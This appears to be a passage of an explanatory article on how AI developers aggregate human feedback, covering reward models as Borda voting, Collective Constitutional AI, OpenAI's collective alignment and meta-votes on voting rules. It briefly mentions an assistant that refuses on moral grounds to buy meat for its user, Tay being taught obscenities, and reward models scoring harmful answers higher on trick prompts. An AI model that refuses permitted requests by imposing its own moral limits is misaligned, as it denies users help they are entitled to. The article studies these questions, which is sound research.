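The Borda scores are 13 for *b*, 12 for *a* and 5 for *c*, so the chatbot learns to favor *b*, although six of the ten raters like *a* best. Option *a* is also worth more on average, because it is worth 10 to each of those six and nothing to the rest, while *b* is worth 3 to nine raters and 1 to the tenth.

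Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have a reason to lie under this rule. If two of the six claimed to prefer *c* to *b*, the score of *b* would fall to 11 and *a* would win. Six of the ten would also rather use a rule that chooses *a*, so Borda would lose to that rule even in a vote counted by Borda.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the theorem to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked long before language models existed. They say people usually see this kind of training as estimating quality from noisy data, which hides the fact that it also settles disagreements. The training therefore acts as a voting rule, although nobody chose that rule by voting.

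### How closely training follows the Borda rule

The theorem assumes that there are unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real training differs from this in several ways, some of which amount to using a different rule.

Borda scores depend on which answers the raters compare. With the ten raters, *b* comes first if the three answers appear equally often. If *c* made up less than a quarter of the answers, *a* would come first, because *b* leads only by beating *c* so heavily. Halpern and colleagues note that chatbots tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the results can depend on how often the chatbot rewords *c*.

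Preparing the data can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority vote. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many one-on-one majority votes they win, and the ten raters get *a*. Collecting only one opinion per pair can have a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that standard training then respects majorities and chooses the Condorcet winner. However, the majority on each pair is then just one person's opinion.

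Limits on the reward model can have worse effects. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. Its main result, explained in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that such a model can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the other. The proof uses two nearly identical answers. The weights that best fit all the other comparisons put these two in the wrong order, and the mistake barely worsens the fit because their scores are so close. The Borda rule never overrides a unanimous preference. Modern reward models learn their own features and are much more flexible, so the theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens.

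Researchers have proposed replacing the Borda rule. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a chatbot so that no other way of answering would beat it in more than half of comparisons on average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identify this method with maximal lotteries, the rules that choose the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise draw lots. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for these rules, partly because the Borda rule can override a majority's favorite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead proposes representing groups of raters in proportion to their size.

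Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a more cautious rule, which estimates a range of scores for each answer and uses the bottom of that range, so strong objections count heavily. They trained reward models on comparisons that raters had judged half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, but one trained on all the data did so 25.1% of the time. The best version of the cautious rule cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

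A developer can switch between some of these rules without asking the raters anything new. The Borda rule, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries all require only the share of raters who prefer each answer to each other answer. Plurality requires each rater's first choice, which can't be worked out from those shares. So the way developers collect opinions limits which rules they can use.

### Collective Constitutional AI

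Some developers have asked the public for written principles instead of comparisons. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, ran a pilot with OpenAI in which members of the US public helped rank the risks of AI, as described in OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. Later that year it worked with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to have members of the public write a "constitution" for a chatbot. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and those judgments help train the chatbot.

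In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but only from people already somewhat familiar with generative AI. Participants could propose statements about how a chatbot should behave, and agree with, disagree with or pass on other people's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275.

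The researchers then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it. This "group-aware consensus" score is meant to protect smaller groups from the majority. Suppose one group is three times as large as the other. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one has 92.5% support overall but scores only 0.70. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74.

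That difference was enough to decide whether a statement went into the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. Huang and colleagues set it by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar so that the training would work and the resulting models would be comparable. They acknowledge that the cut-off had no true reference point, and that they could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight.

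The participants voted on the statements, but the researchers chose the formula and the cut-off. Huang and colleagues do not describe participants voting on either.

The organizers also made many smaller decisions, which Anthropic details in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a web post with the same title as the paper. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion. The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove as hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, under criteria set in advance. The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and that it is not sure it made the right choice. The team did not rank the principles by priority, which left the model to resolve any conflicts.

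The public constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A small model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well on language and math. This was a research model, and Claude continued to rely on a constitution curated by Anthropic employees. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude. It lists several Claude models as authors and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers.

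### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI has run pilot studies with about 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers.

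OpenAI used no fixed formula to turn these rankings into changes to the Model Spec. It had an AI model rank the same answers according to the existing Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after studying the participants' views, and an AI model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change.

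OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks the study had not covered, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants to check the final proposals, and its account describes no vote on how to combine their views.

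In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more data from the same study. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, explain that participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, such as citing evidence or staying neutral, on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could add criteria of their own, which nobody else rated. To score an answer, the researchers take each criterion it meets, multiply the average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and add up the results. (They then divide by the highest possible score.)

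The fourth root is a compromise between adding up the ratings and averaging them. A criterion that sixteen people rate at 6 on average adds 12 points, and one that only its author rates, at 10, adds 10. The first criterion would have won 96 to 10 if the researchers had added up the ratings, and lost 6 to 10 if they had averaged them.

Hitzig and colleagues tested these scores in a follow-up study, in which 982 people ranked three answers to each prompt they saw. One was the answer ranked highest in the original study, and the other two were AI-written revisions of it. The researchers combined the rankings by averaging each answer's position, which is equivalent to the Borda rule. The scores put about three quarters of the pairs of answers in the same order as this combined ranking. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences, and they released the data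 partly so that others could try different methods.

OpenAI still controls the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, and that a broad group of staff from across the company approves the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

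## Letting a population choose the aggregation rule for an AI system

Anthropic, OpenAI and their partners asked people how a chatbot should behave, but decided for themselves how to combine the answers. A developer could let people make that decision too, by listing several aggregation rules and holding a *meta-vote* to choose among them. The meta-vote would need a rule of its own, so the developer would face the same regress as any club or country.

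### The case for letting developers choose

A developer can end the regress by picking a rule, and someone has to do this at some level. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three questions that designers must answer before an AI system can follow the views of society: whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. A vote can reopen these questions later, but the first vote depends on the designers' answers. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to extend it to them. Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid imposing some of their own views, and that the ideal of giving people a say in what affects them only weakly supports letting society decide.

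This argument shows that developers must make the first choice, but they could limit that choice to how the meta-vote works. A better reason for them to choose the final rule is that they know more about how rules behave and can test them in advance.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that makes such tests easy. The system learns a small model of each person's preferences and assembles some of these models into a "jury". Each juror ranks the chatbot's candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. A developer can swap the voting rule without retraining anything. In a trial with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the makeup of the jury and the voting rule could substantially affect the outcome. Freedman mainly used instant runoff because it prevents near-copies of an answer from splitting the vote, a problem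 few members of the public would think of.

Developers may also worry that a popular choice will be a bad one, since a legitimate process can still produce a bad norm. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms.

But a developer can know how rules behave and still not know whose views should prevail when people disagree. Even experts on voting have not agreed on the best rule, as Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*. Developers also have their own interests. A company might prefer a rule that favors bland answers because they cause fewer complaints, or one that gives more weight to its best customers.

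### The case for a meta-vote

One argument for a vote is that an AI system's rules can restrict people who never agreed to them. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user on moral grounds. The designers cannot prove that their moral view is correct, so they need another justification for imposing it, which the consent of the people affected might provide.

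However, Steingrüber and Baum argue that the refusal is coercive only if the user has no reasonable alternative. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop, is no worse off than a customer at a vegan supermarket. Ensuring that people can choose among differently designed systems might therefore prevent coercion without a vote.

Switching may not be easy, though, especially when an assistant comes built into a device or service, as Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They think the moral case for giving up control is strongest when a decision affects third parties, people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. The rule behind an assistant that millions of people need for work could meet all three conditions, while the rule behind a film recommender probably would not.

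A vote could also limit the developer's ability to pick whichever rule suits it best. To hold a meta-vote, a developer would have to say what its current rule is, even if nobody chose that rule deliberately, and what the alternatives are. It could publish that information without a vote, but then it could still pick the rule itself.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that deliberately applying voting theory would make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. Acceptance gives the clearest reason to let people vote on the rule itself. The accuracy argument is harder to extend to such a vote, because a crowd can be right about which rule is best only if there is an independent standard for "best", and disagreement about that standard is part of the reason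 for holding the vote.

Like any vote on a rule, a meta-vote needs its own justification, which Steingrüber and Baum call the "bootstrapping problem". Users who lose a meta-vote have consented to the result only if they accepted the vote in the first place.

### One hundred users and a menu of rules

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and three possible policies on political questions. Under policy *a* it never gives an opinion, under *b* it gives one only alongside the opposing arguments, and under *c* it gives one freely. The users rank the policies as follows:

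| | 55 users | 45 users |
|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b |
| Second | b | c |
| Worst | c | a |

Majority rule chooses *a*, which beats each of the others by 55 votes to 45. The Borda rule gives *b* 145 points, *a* 110 and *c* 45, so it chooses *b*. A developer could defend *a* because most users like it best, or *b* because nobody likes it least.

If the developer offers only these two rules in a meta-vote, 55 users prefer majority rule and 45 prefer the Borda rule. With two options, the Borda rule picks whichever one most voters prefer, so using it for the meta-vote would also select majority rule.

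Suppose the developer adds a third rule, "keep the current policy", and the current policy is *c*. All 100 users prefer *b* to *c*, so they all rank the new rule below the Borda rule. If the developer counts the meta-vote by the Borda rule, the Borda rule gets 145 points, majority rule 110 and the new rule 45. The Borda rule now selects itself and the chatbot adopts *b*, although no user's preferences have changed.

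A near-copy of the Borda rule would work just as well if every user ranked it just below the original, as with the companion rules described earlier. Either trick works as long as fewer than two thirds of users prefer *a*.

A developer that wants *b* could also leave majority rule off the menu. Antiplurality chooses *b* too, because nobody ranks it last, so a menu of Borda and antiplurality leads to *b* whichever rule people vote for. If the developer wants *a*, it can offer the original two rules, or count the meta-vote by majority. Whoever writes the menu and picks the counting method can therefore decide the result of a vote that looks fair.

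Letting users nominate rules would stop the developer from leaving out a popular one, but a faction could nominate near-copies of its favorite. Instant runoff would make the copies harmless. In this example, though, it would also make majority rule win, so even a sensible precaution against manipulation favors one side.

### What the formal results imply

By Koray's theorem, dictatorships are the only neutral and unanimous rules guaranteed to choose themselves, but this doesn't imply that a particular meta-vote will go badly. Here majority rule selects itself from every menu because *a* beats both other policies one-on-one.

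A short menu of voting rules may usually include at least one that selects itself. In the model of Borda, plurality and antiplurality described earlier, this happened about 98% of the time. But that model has only three options and assumes that every division of opinion is equally likely, so it is weak evidence about real chatbot users.

Users may find it easier to agree if they don't know which side they will be on. Suppose the 100 users expect many questions that will split opinion in the same way, and each user has a 55% chance of being in the majority each time. Under majority rule, a user gets their favorite policy 55% of the time and their least favorite 45% of the time. Under the Borda rule, they get their favorite 45% of the time and their second choice 55%.

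If each user values their favorite policy at 1, their second choice at v and their least favorite at 0, majority rule has an expected value of 0.55 and the Borda rule 0.45 + 0.55v, so the Borda rule is better whenever v is above about 0.18. All 100 users might therefore choose it in advance, even though 55 of them would vote against it on any single question. If there are only two policies, the two rules pick the same winner, and uncertain users with equal stakes have good reason to accept simple majority.

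This agreement breaks down if the same 55 users are on the same side every time. Under majority rule, they always get their favorite policy and the other 45 always get their least favorite. The larger bloc then has no selfish reason to accept the Borda rule, and the smaller one has no reason to accept majority rule. Users of a global chatbot may well have lasting divisions like this over religion or politics. If so, a meta-vote would mostly show which bloc is larger.

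### Voting on rules for questions nobody has seen

Unlike Koray's voters, a chatbot's users do not know what each rule would choose. Halpern and colleagues describe the range of possible answers as "effectively unbounded". People compare only a tiny share of those answers, and the system has to generalize to new answers, prompts and people. A rule's effect in practice therefore depends partly on which answers the chatbot generates and how well the system generalizes.

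It isn't obvious what options the rule should choose among. Conitzer and colleagues consider individual answers, probabilities of giving different answers, and all possible settings of the network, which they think would be impossible for people to evaluate. Giving different answers at different times might be fairer on a controversial question, since any one answer will leave something out. Users who like a rule for choosing single answers may not like what it does when the options are probabilities.

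A developer could publish what each rule would have done on a sample of past prompts, so that users could judge the rules by their results. The choice of prompts would then matter, much as the choice of menu does. With three possible answers, Borda and majority rule always agree when more than two thirds of users share a favorite, so the two rules would look identical on a sample of uncontroversial prompts, but they could look very different on a sample of closely divided ones.

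Users could also judge the rules on principle. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, propose a formal way to describe people's preferences about both how a group decides and what it chooses. For instance, someone can insist, without seeing any prompts, that a rule should never pick an answer that everyone likes less than some other answer.

Popular principles may conflict. For example, if users voted separately for anonymity, neutrality and a definite winner without drawing lots, the developer would have to drop one of the three or hold another vote.

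### Who gets to vote

A developer must decide who may vote before counting any votes. In the example, suppose the developer also includes eleven people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by it, and all eleven rank the policies *b*, *c*, *a*. Policy *b* then beats *a* by 56 votes to 55, so majority rule now agrees with the Borda rule in choosing *b*.

There are good reasons to include people who don't use the system. Baum gives the example of a driverless car that learns how to drive from its passengers. They may want to travel fast, while everyone else would prefer less pollution but has no say if only passengers count. A study Baum cites found that the way engineers program such cars can change their energy efficiency by 13% per mile.

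Other groups cannot take part in the usual way. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations and animals can take part only through representatives, which raises the question of who chooses those representatives. AI systems might one day have a claim to vote too. Baum notes that people could make enough copies of them to outvote everyone else, and that excluding them for this reason alone could be unjust.

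Votes could also be weighted unequally. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether more experienced evaluators should count for more. A system that learns from every interaction gives extra weight to its busiest users, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority soon taught it to produce obscenities. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

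Asking everyone may be impractical, so Conitzer and colleagues consider random samples, elected representatives and systems in which people can delegate their votes. A random sample is probably harder for an organized campaign to capture than an open online poll, but the developer, or whoever runs the process, still has to decide which population to sample. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how people might manipulate such a process, in extreme cases by changing who makes up society. Baum's response relies on ethics to judge which attempts at influence are acceptable and on governance to stop the others.

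### Ways to share the choice

Developers and the public can share control in several ways. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six levels of public power:

- Level 0: the developer decides alone.
- Level 1: a public process gives advice.
- Level 2: the process produces a complete decision, which the developer may amend or veto in ways it has set out beforehand.
- Level 3: the decision is binding.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically when certain conditions arise, such as the release of a new model.
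- Level 5: the public also controls when and how these processes take place.

Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution reached level 1 at most.

A developer could keep the decision but commit to choosing the rule by a public test, such as the one Berker and colleagues propose. The developer lists the acceptable rules, splits the voters at random into two groups, and applies each rule to both groups. It repeats this many times and adopts the rule whose results differ least between the groups. This is meant to keep the outcome from depending too much on which people the developer happened to ask.

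With the 100 users, the Borda rule chooses *b* in both groups about 97% of the time. Majority rule chooses *a* in both groups only about 63% of the time, because a ten-vote lead can easily disappear in one group. The Borda rule therefore does better on this test, even though 55 users would vote for majority rule.

Berker and colleagues say that formally justifying the choice of rule can stop a powerful actor from changing the rules for its own benefit. But the developer still controls the list of rules and the test. People may also misreport their preferences once they know how the test works, and the method does not account for this.

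Tests for choosing rules can face impossibility results too. Berker and colleagues prove that no test that treats all voters alike can meet three conditions:

- If every voter's ranking turns upside down, the test should switch to the mirror-image rule, for example from plurality to antiplurality.
- If everything below first place is random noise, it should pick plurality.
- If it picks some of the same rules for two separate groups, it should pick exactly those rules for the combined group.

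Their test meets the first two conditions and fails the third. They argue that the third matters less, because a rule that suits two different groups may not suit the combined group. A developer that disagrees could reasonably choose another test and might end up with a different rule.

**A vote on the developer's menu.** The developer could instead use expertise to remove the rules it considers seriously defective, then let users vote on the rest. Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar division of labor, in which the public suggests which moral reasons are relevant and experts can add to them or veto some. The developer could abuse its power to exclude rules. Requiring it to publish a reason for each exclusion would make abuse easier to notice, but wouldn't rule it out.

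If changing the rule required a two-thirds vote, the 100 users would keep whichever rule came first, because neither the 55 who prefer majority rule nor the 45 who prefer the Borda rule could reach that threshold. A high threshold is therefore hard to defend if the developer chose the first rule alone.

The threshold must also bind the developer. A company that controls training could change how it collects or processes feedback, and so change the effective rule without holding a vote. Unless the company can bind itself not to do this, the users' vote is only advisory. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask whether a developer is technically and legally able to bind itself, as well as whether it has promised to.

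Users could review their choice of rule on a schedule. A vote could be binding for two years, for example, after which they would vote again. This limits the damage from a poor first choice and gives new users a say. Freedman makes a related case for regularly adding new jurors by imagining a widely used AI system built in 1956 that still applied its creators' values. A review may also show that a different rule now works better. Berker and colleagues found that in 21 of the 25 American city elections they tested, at least one rule gave the same ranking in both groups on every split they tried, but which rule did so varied between elections.

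The main question with a review is what happens if users disagree. If keeping a rule takes two thirds of the votes, neither majority rule, with 55 supporters, nor the Borda rule, with 45, would have enough. If the decision then goes back to the developer, users lose their power by disagreeing. If the old rule stays in force, the review is no different from an ordinary vote to replace it. An independent body could choose a temporary rule, but someone would have to appoint it.

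Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving groups their own AI systems. The 55 users could have a chatbot that follows *a*, and the other 45 could have one that follows *b*. Everyone would get their favorite policy, and nobody would need to choose between Borda and majority rule. The developer would still decide which versions to offer. Halpern and colleagues note that personalizing a system can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Separate systems also don't help when one person's choice affects others. For example, each passenger could have a car that drives as fast as they like, but everyone would still share the pollution.
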